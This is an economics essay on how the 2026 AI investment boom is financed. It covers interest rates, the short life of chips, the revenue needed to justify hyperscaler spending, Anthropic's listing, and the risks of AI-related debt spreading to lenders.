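Real interest rates have risen since 2023, and long-term real yields are at their highest in two decades, according to Haver Analytics' *The Contest for Capital* (2026). If surplus saving were driving the boom, real rates should be low. Vamvakidis and Wu attribute the rise in government bond yields to renewed inflation, worries about government debt and, in some countries, stronger growth than expected. Inflation raises nominal yields but not real ones, so the other two explanations matter more for real yields.

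The example with two regions shows how large imbalances and higher rates can go together. Each of three changes resembles something that has happened recently. East wants to invest 80 less, as China has. West's companies want to invest 80 more, as the hyperscalers do. West's government saves 80 less, like the American government. Starting from 4 percent:

| What changes | Real interest rate | East lends to West |
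|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 0 |
| West's government saves 80 less and its companies want to invest 80 more | 6% | 80 |
| Those two changes, and East wants to invest 80 less | 5% | 120 |

In the last row, East's large surplus keeps the rate below the 6 percent it would otherwise be. The rate is still higher than at the start because West's demand for money has grown by more than East's supply. In this example, the surplus makes the boom cheaper but does not cause it.

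AI may itself be raising interest rates. In Wachter and Wachter's model, investors see a real chance that AI will make the economy far more productive. Because they expect to be richer, they have less reason to save now, and the safe interest rate rises by about half a percentage point. They also demand about three percentage points more return for holding shares, because they can't tell how large the boom will be.

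Companies in rich countries, which were net lenders in the early 2000s, are also becoming net borrowers. According to Haver Analytics, those in Germany and France already are, with other countries close behind. American companies as a whole still earn more cash than they spend, though the hyperscalers among them are borrowing more. If the change lasts, companies will compete for the world's savings instead of adding to them.

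The price of risk does fit the excess saving view. Investors are accepting little extra return for taking risks, even though safe returns are high. Lichtenberg notes that share valuations are high and that companies pay only slightly more to borrow than governments do. Savers who are short of good investments would behave this way, but so would savers who are confident about AI. The evidence from the late 1990s is ambiguous in the same way.

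### Why cheap money matters less for chips

Even if a glut did lower interest rates, it would do less for AI than it did for housing, because AI equipment wears out or becomes obsolete quickly. Suppose a company borrows $100 to buy an asset that will be worthless after n years, and repays the loan with interest in equal yearly instalments. If the interest rate is r, each instalment is

100r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n).

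With a long-lived asset, the borrower repays the $100 over many years, so interest makes up most of each instalment. For a chip that lasts five years, most of each instalment repays the loan, so a lower interest rate saves little. The table compares interest rates of 10 and 6 percent. The last row uses Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for a 200-megawatt data centre campus, with $5.6 billion of computing equipment and $2.6 billion of buildings and power connections. The calculation assumes that the equipment lasts five years and the rest lasts thirty.

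| Yearly cost per $100 | At 10% | At 6% | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip lasting 5 years | $26.4 | $23.7 | 10% |
| House lasting 30 years | $10.6 | $7.3 | 32% |
| Data centre campus | $21.4 | $18.5 | 13% |

A fall of four percentage points is far larger than any estimate of how much foreign saving lowered American interest rates in the 2000s. A fall from 6 to 5 percent is closer to those estimates, and it cuts the yearly cost of the chip by less than 3 percent and the yearly cost of the house by about 10 percent.

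The life of a chip matters much more than the interest rate. If a chip lasts four years instead of five, its yearly cost at 6 percent interest rises from $23.7 to $28.9 for each $100 spent, or about 22 percent. That is twice the effect of raising the interest rate from 6 to 10 percent. A company deciding whether to buy chips should therefore worry more about how soon they will become obsolete, and what customers will pay to use them, than about the cost of borrowing.

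Interest rates matter more for the buildings and power connections, which last much longer than the computing equipment and are mostly financed by outside lenders. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that debt often covers 70 to 80 percent of their cost, while hyperscalers pay for most of the computing equipment with their own money. Cheap credit therefore most affects developers who build data centres to rent out, and a rise in rates would hurt them first.

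Rates also affect AI companies through their share prices. If a developer expects most of its profits ten or twenty years from now, higher rates greatly reduce what those profits are worth today. A $100 profit in fifteen years is worth about $42 today at 6 percent and about $24 at 10 percent. Higher rates could therefore make it much harder for AI developers to raise money by selling shares, even if the cost of a year's computing hardly changed because chips are short-lived assets.

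## How to judge whether AI spending is a bubble

Arguments about an AI bubble usually mix up three questions: whether assets are overpriced, whether companies are building too much, and whether there is a risk of a financial crisis. The answers can differ, as they did in the dot-com collapse, and each question needs different evidence.

| Question | What past booms suggest | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
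| Are AI shares overpriced? | About half of the industries whose shares doubled in two years and far outpaced the market then crashed | Prices against plausible profits, and how many new shares companies are selling |
| Are companies building too much? | Builders of fibre networks expected demand too soon and underestimated competition | Revenue against the yearly cost of the equipment, and how fast that equipment loses value |
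| Would a fall cause a financial crisis? | Crashes do most harm when investors have borrowed and banks bear the losses | Who holds the debt, when it falls due and what lenders charge |

### What buyers of AI shares are paying for

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each in the largest listing ever. The shares closed at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That was about 22 times its annualised revenue.

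Suppose Anthropic's shareholders want a return of 10 percent a year, receive no dividends, and can sell the company in ten years for 25 times its yearly profit. By then it must be worth about $4.5 trillion and earn about $180 billion a year. If a quarter of revenue is profit, revenue must reach about $730 billion, nine times the current level, which requires growth of about 25 percent a year. Amazon's revenue grew that fast between 2011 and 2021, from $48 billion to $470 billion, but its profit in 2021 was only about 7 percent of revenue. Anthropic's price is therefore high but could be justified.

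Two other signs resemble the dot-com years. Anthropic sold only about 5 percent of its shares, and a similar scarcity helped push up Palm's price in 2000. But Anthropic's shares rose a modest 17 percent on their first day, compared with an average of 65 percent for new listings in 1999 and 2000. Companies are also selling shares on a huge scale, which Greenwood and colleagues found to be a warning of a crash. The three largest listings in history all took place between June and November 2026. They were Anthropic, the memory-chip maker SK Hynix, and SpaceX, which is borrowing heavily to buy Nvidia chips.

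Wachter and Wachter apply a similar test to the whole American stock market. In May 2026 the S&P 500, an index of large companies, paid dividends equal to 1.06 percent of its price. If investors require about 8 percent a year after inflation, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year indefinitely. If they lowered that expectation to 6 percent, shares would lose almost half their value.

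That 7 percent assumes that investors demand an extra 5 percentage points of return a year for the risk of holding shares. If they demand 3 points, the same price requires growth of just under 5 percent. Companies also buy back their own shares, which lets dividends per share grow faster than the companies do. Share prices clearly depend on a lot of growth, but nobody can work out from them exactly how much.

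### What one year of spending has to earn

Wachter and Wachter put the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at $755 billion in 2026. They spent $155 billion in 2022, before the boom, so AI has to justify roughly $600 billion of extra spending. Van Nieuwerburgh's cost figures for a data centre campus suggest that about $400 billion of this pays for chips and other computing equipment, and $200 billion for buildings and power connections, which might last thirty years.

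The instalment formula used earlier for chips and houses gives the yearly cost of these assets. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors in AI require a return of 15 percent a year. At that rate, if chips last five years, the equipment costs $119 billion a year and the buildings $30 billion. If electricity, staff, sales and other running costs take 40 percent of revenue, which is a guess, the other 60 percent has to cover the total of roughly $150 billion, so the companies need about $250 billion of revenue a year.

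| Chips last | Yearly cost of the assets, at 15% | Revenue needed, at 15% | Revenue needed, at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $206 billion | $343 billion | $303 billion |
| 5 years | $150 billion | $250 billion | $211 billion |
| 7 years | $127 billion | $211 billion | $172 billion |

If running costs took 20 percent of revenue instead of 40, every revenue figure would be a quarter lower. The life of the chips matters even more, since shortening it from seven years to three adds more than $130 billion a year.

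These figures cover only 2026 spending. If chips last five years and the required return is 15 percent, the extra spending from 2024 to 2026 would have to bring in about $370 billion a year. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the five companies will spend $1,090 billion in 2027, which would raise the total to about $760 billion a year.

### What AI companies earn

OpenAI had annualised revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, nearly 20 percent below its target, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic reported about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Both figures are recent sales scaled up to a full year, and the companies may calculate them differently.

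OpenAI and Anthropic together have sales of about $131 billion a year. If chips last five years, that is roughly half the revenue needed to justify the 2026 spending, and about a third of the revenue needed to justify the spending since 2024. The actual gap is smaller, because Google and Meta use AI to sell advertising, and cloud companies sell AI software and rent chips to many other businesses. But a good part of the cloud companies' AI revenue is what OpenAI and Anthropic pay them for computing, and adding those payments to the two developers' sales would count the same dollars twice.

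AI revenue is also growing much faster than spending. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.5 billion in the second (Fortune, 2026) and $16.8 billion in the third (Dina, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, 2026). The third-quarter figure was about twelve times that of a year earlier (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026*, 2026). If OpenAI and Anthropic tripled their combined revenue, they would cover the bill for 2024 to 2026 on their own. They would need nearly six times their current revenue to cover 2027 as well.

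Anthropic's growth is already slowing, from 143 percent between the first and second quarters to 46 percent between the second and third. In its filing, the company warns of a sharp slowdown (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*).

Anthropic's costs give a better idea of whether customers are paying enough. The company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, about 3 percent of revenue, though it was profitable on an adjusted basis, which leaves out some costs. Its customers therefore already pay for nearly all the computing it rents, including what it uses for research. The weak point is its purchase and lease commitments, which total $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. Of that, $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030, an average of about $108 billion a year, which is a third more than its present annual revenue.

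### What better technology does to chips already installed

Falling costs can make old chips either more valuable or worthless. Better software raises the output of every chip, including those already in place, and the effect on their owners depends on how customers respond to lower prices. If demand rises by ε percent for each 1 percent fall in price, and software multiplies the output of every chip by E, then each chip's revenue is multiplied by

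E^(1 − 1/ε).

Suppose software doubles each chip's output. If the price elasticity of demand, ε, is 2, the price of AI services falls by 29 percent and each chip earns 41 percent more. If ε is 0.5, the price falls by three-quarters and each chip earns half as much. Owners of fibre networks faced something like the second case around 2000. The rapid growth of AI revenue suggests that demand has responded more strongly so far.

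Better chips make old ones less profitable. Suppose an old chip earns $100 a year and costs $20 to run. If new chips halve the price of computing, it earns $50, and its profit after running costs falls from $80 to $30. If the price drops below a fifth of its old level, the chip no longer covers its running costs, and the owner should switch it off even though it still works.

Steadily falling prices also force owners to recover their money early. If a chip's revenue drops by 30 percent a year, a $100 chip that lasts five years has to earn $49 in its first year, instead of the $30 needed with steady revenue. The 2026 spending would then need about $380 billion of revenue in its first year instead of $250 billion. If a company waits for demand to catch up, as the second owners of the fibre networks could, most of its equipment will lose its value in the meantime.

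### What the spending implies if companies are right

Wachter and Wachter ask how much more productive AI must have become for the spending to make sense. In their model, AI companies add capital until the last dollar earns 40 cents a year, 15 for investors and 25 to replace chips that last about four years. If the technology becomes twice as productive, the companies want twice as much capital, so the growth in their capital shows how large a productivity gain they expect.

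Before the boom, the five companies spent $155 billion a year. If that just replaced the quarter of their capital that wore out each year, they had $620 billion of it. Between 2024 and 2027 they will spend about $2,450 billion, by Wachter and Wachter's count, which is enough to raise their capital to about $1,670 billion. Of that spending, $155 billion replaces worn-out equipment in the first year, $1,050 billion enlarges the stock, and $1,250 billion covers the next three years of replacing a quarter of the larger stock annually. Their capital would then be about 2.7 times its earlier level, so productivity in the AI sector must have risen by the same factor.

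The factor is 2.0 for Amazon and 6.1 for Oracle, so Oracle is making by far the largest bet relative to its past.

The model assumes that managers are right, but Wachter and Wachter say they may not be. In a race where the winner takes most of the market, companies together build too much, because each builds for customers that only one of them can have. Managers can also be too cautious, in which case 2.7 is an underestimate. For contrast, Wachter and Wachter cite a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity across the economy by only about 0.7 percent over ten years. His estimate predates much of what customers now pay for, but if it were roughly right, most of the present spending could not pay for itself.

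Later growth depends on whether there are further breakthroughs as large as the first. Wachter and Wachter give one an even chance in 2029 and again in 2030:

| Further breakthroughs | Chance | Extra GDP from AI by 2030 | AI's share of output | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

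They chose even odds because these express the greatest possible uncertainty, so the chances in the table are not estimates.

The first row is the most useful for judging a bubble. In it, AI is as productive as the companies believed when they invested, yet yearly spending later falls 60 percent below its 2027 level because the companies have finished building and only need to replace what wears out. Orders for chips would collapse, and chip makers' shares would probably crash. A crash in spending would therefore not prove that AI had failed or that the companies had invested foolishly.

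The model also predicts higher interest rates, but the rise of half a percentage point described earlier applies to an economy that AI has almost entirely taken over. While AI's share is only 8 percent, the safe rate rises by less than 0.2 points. Faster growth would also make governments less likely to default, which could lower their borrowing rates by 0.2 to 0.4 points.

Interest rates have risen, as the model predicts. The ten-year Treasury yield was 5.08 percent on 2 December, and traders were nearly certain that the Federal Reserve would raise its rate the following week, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). When the yield reached 5.31 percent in October, a Goldman Sachs strategist blamed AI companies' demand for capital (董, in *SpaceX、博通、甲骨文密集天量发债*). But attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz had also pushed oil to about $95 a barrel, and higher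 oil prices raise inflation, which raises bond yields. The rise is too large for the model to explain alone, and it is even harder to reconcile with the excess saving view.

### Whether demand, lenders and neighbours will allow it

Supporters of the build-out argue that demand exceeds supply. Much of Wachter and Wachter's estimate for 2027 rests on signed agreements. Amazon, for example, has agreed to provide 2 gigawatts of computing capacity to OpenAI and 5 gigawatts to Anthropic, and Alphabet has contracts to supply its own chips. Microsoft had signed $196.6 billion of leases that had not yet begun by March 2026, up from $92.7 billion in June 2025. Signed agreements are a stronger basis for building than the telecoms companies had, since they built in the hope of winning traffic later. However, two of the largest customers are AI developers that can honour their contracts only if their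 revenue keeps growing quickly or investors keep funding them.

Paul Krugman (2026) predicted in October, in *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?*, that two obstacles would force companies to postpone or cancel many projects, leaving the build-out well short of the plans. The first is that lenders are becoming warier of funding the projects, partly because cheaper and adequate Chinese models will hold down profits. The second is that most Americans oppose data centres. New York State has introduced a one-year moratorium on large new ones, and officials have repeatedly refused permits for a gas pipeline to Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico. Krugman thinks a slowdown would be good because it would let the bubble deflate instead of bursting.

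His forecast fits weaker borrowers better than strong ones. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft raised their spending plans during 2026, and Anthropic raised about $81 billion from shareholders on a day when American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Local opposition to data centres also helps the industry. When officials refuse permits for new ones, the existing ones become scarcer and their owners can charge more, and the refusals may prevent some overbuilding.

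Krugman's argument is nearly the opposite of the excess saving view, though Derman credits him with a version of that view for 2008. Krugman expects the AI boom to end because the money "simply won't be there". If he is right, AI companies have used up the savings that investors were willing to provide, and the world had enough places to invest its savings.

Perez has described AI as a further step in the computer revolution that began in 1971, not a new revolution. If so, the steady deployment period should have begun, and established companies should be paying for AI out of their profits. They did so in the first years of the boom, but the borrowing in 2026 looks more like the financial frenzy she associates with the earlier installation period.

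### Whether losses would spread

A crash would hurt the economy even if no bank failed. In the last quarter of 2025, AI spending accounted for about a fifth of the growth in American GDP over the previous year, according to Wachter and Wachter. If spending fell from the 2027 estimate to the $441 billion in their first scenario, the drop would be about 2 percent of American GDP, although chip makers in Taiwan and South Korea would bear much of it. Microsoft, Nvidia, SpaceX and Anthropic were together worth about $11 trillion in late November, so a fall of 40 percent, the size that Greenwood and colleagues count as a crash, would cost their shareholders about $4.4 trillion.

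Share prices have been unsteady but have not collapsed. AI shares recovered at the start of December from a sell-off in November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). They fell again on 4 December after the news about OpenAI's revenue, when the Nasdaq lost 2.4 percent and Nvidia 7.8 percent.

A financial crisis depends more on debt than on share prices. By October 2026, Goldman Sachs had counted more than $575 billion of new AI-related debt worldwide that year, or a little under 2 percent of American GDP. Between 2002 and 2007, American mortgage debt grew each year by about 7 percent of GDP. AI borrowing is much smaller so far, but it is growing fast. Bonds from hyperscalers and data centre projects made up 5.8 percent of global bond sales in 2026, three times their share in 2025.

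The best-known worry is CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies. The Economist reported in October that the yield on one of its bonds had risen from 10 to 15 percent since July (quoted in Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al*, 2026). By early November, CoreWeave's 2032 bond yielded more than 16 percent, according to Owen's *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (2026). Owen adds that insurance against default had become more expensive even for the strongest companies, though from low levels, and that CNBC linked the rise to new political obstacles for data centres.

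This insurance is called a credit default swap, and its price can be used to roughly estimate the chance of default. In October, insuring CoreWeave's debt for five years cost 11.17 percent of the insured amount a year. If lenders expect to recover 40 percent of their money after a default, they expect to lose 60 percent, so the price implies a default chance of 11.17 / 60, or 18.6 percent a year. At that rate, the company has an 81.4 percent chance of surviving each year. Its chance of surviving all five is 0.814^5, or about 36 percent, so its chance of defaulting within five years is about 64 percent. The true chance of default is probably lower, because sellers of insurance also charge for the risk they take.

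CoreWeave's trouble could spread to the owners of the buildings it rents. According to 董's *Coreweave是否会引爆美国垃圾债市场？*, CoreWeave is the only tenant behind seven junk bonds worth $14.1 billion, almost a third of the junk bonds that finance single data centre projects. In late September those seven bonds paid about 4 percentage points more than safe bonds, while similar bonds on data centres rented by Amazon paid about 1.5 points more. Lenders were therefore still distinguishing good tenants from bad ones, whereas buyers of subprime mortgage bonds in 2006 hardly looked at differences between borrowers.

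Oracle would be a larger problem. Its debt is near the bottom of investment grade, and Deutsche Bank warned in October that a downgrade would force many institutions to sell. Short-term bank loans also finance some chip purchases for companies like Oracle, while the leases behind them run for 15 to 19 years. The borrowers will have to refinance between 2028 and 2032 on whatever terms lenders then offer. South Korean banks in 1997 and European banks in 2008 could not renew similar short-term loans, though theirs fell due within weeks or months.

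Banks are less directly exposed than in 2008, but they lend to the funds that lend to AI companies. In the IMF's test of a severe downturn, banks holding 22 percent of the world's bank assets end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18 percent a year earlier. Vamvakidis and Wu say these banks' links with other financial institutions are deepening. Some private credit funds have promised to lend on demand, so in a crisis their borrowers could all ask for money just as the funds ran short. Governments have less room to help than in the past because their debt is already high. Vamvakidis and Wu want regulators to limit borrowing in AI and private credit, and to make banks hold more capital against loans to both.

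Regulators can act without first deciding whether AI is a bubble, according to *Confessions of a Repentant Bubble Theorist* (Barlevy, 2022). Barlevy, a Chicago Fed economist, once thought that models of bubbles would tell policymakers when to act. He changed his mind after working with Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale on the model in *Asset Price Booms and Macroeconomic Policy*. In that model, lenders cannot tell productive borrowers from speculators, so speculators can keep the gains if prices rise and default if they fall. Each default wastes resources, and the waste grows with the amount borrowed.

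Suppose a data centre is equally likely to be worth $160 million or $40 million next year. Its average value is $100 million, so a price of $100 million is not a bubble. An owner who paid entirely with shareholders' money might lose $60 million, but nobody would default. An owner who borrowed $90 million would default in the bad case, and collecting what remained might cost the lender another $9 million in legal fees and forced sales. The loan therefore makes society worse off, even though the data centre was fairly priced.

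In Barlevy's model, a limit on total lending solves this. Productive borrowers outbid speculators for the loans that remain, and lenders with money left over buy the risky asset themselves. The asset's price does not change, but a fall in the price no longer causes defaults. Higher interest rates can also reduce borrowing, but only by making people poorer today.

The approach suits AI because nobody can yet say what a data centre will earn in 2030, but it is already known that debt covers about 90 percent of the cost of Meta's Hyperion campus. It also helps explain why the dot-com crash did less harm than the housing crash, since investors had borrowed little against technology shares, as Barlevy notes. But a limit on AI lending would be harder to enforce than one on mortgages. Regulators can restrain banks directly, but much of the debt now comes from private credit funds and the separate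 companies that own chips and data centres.
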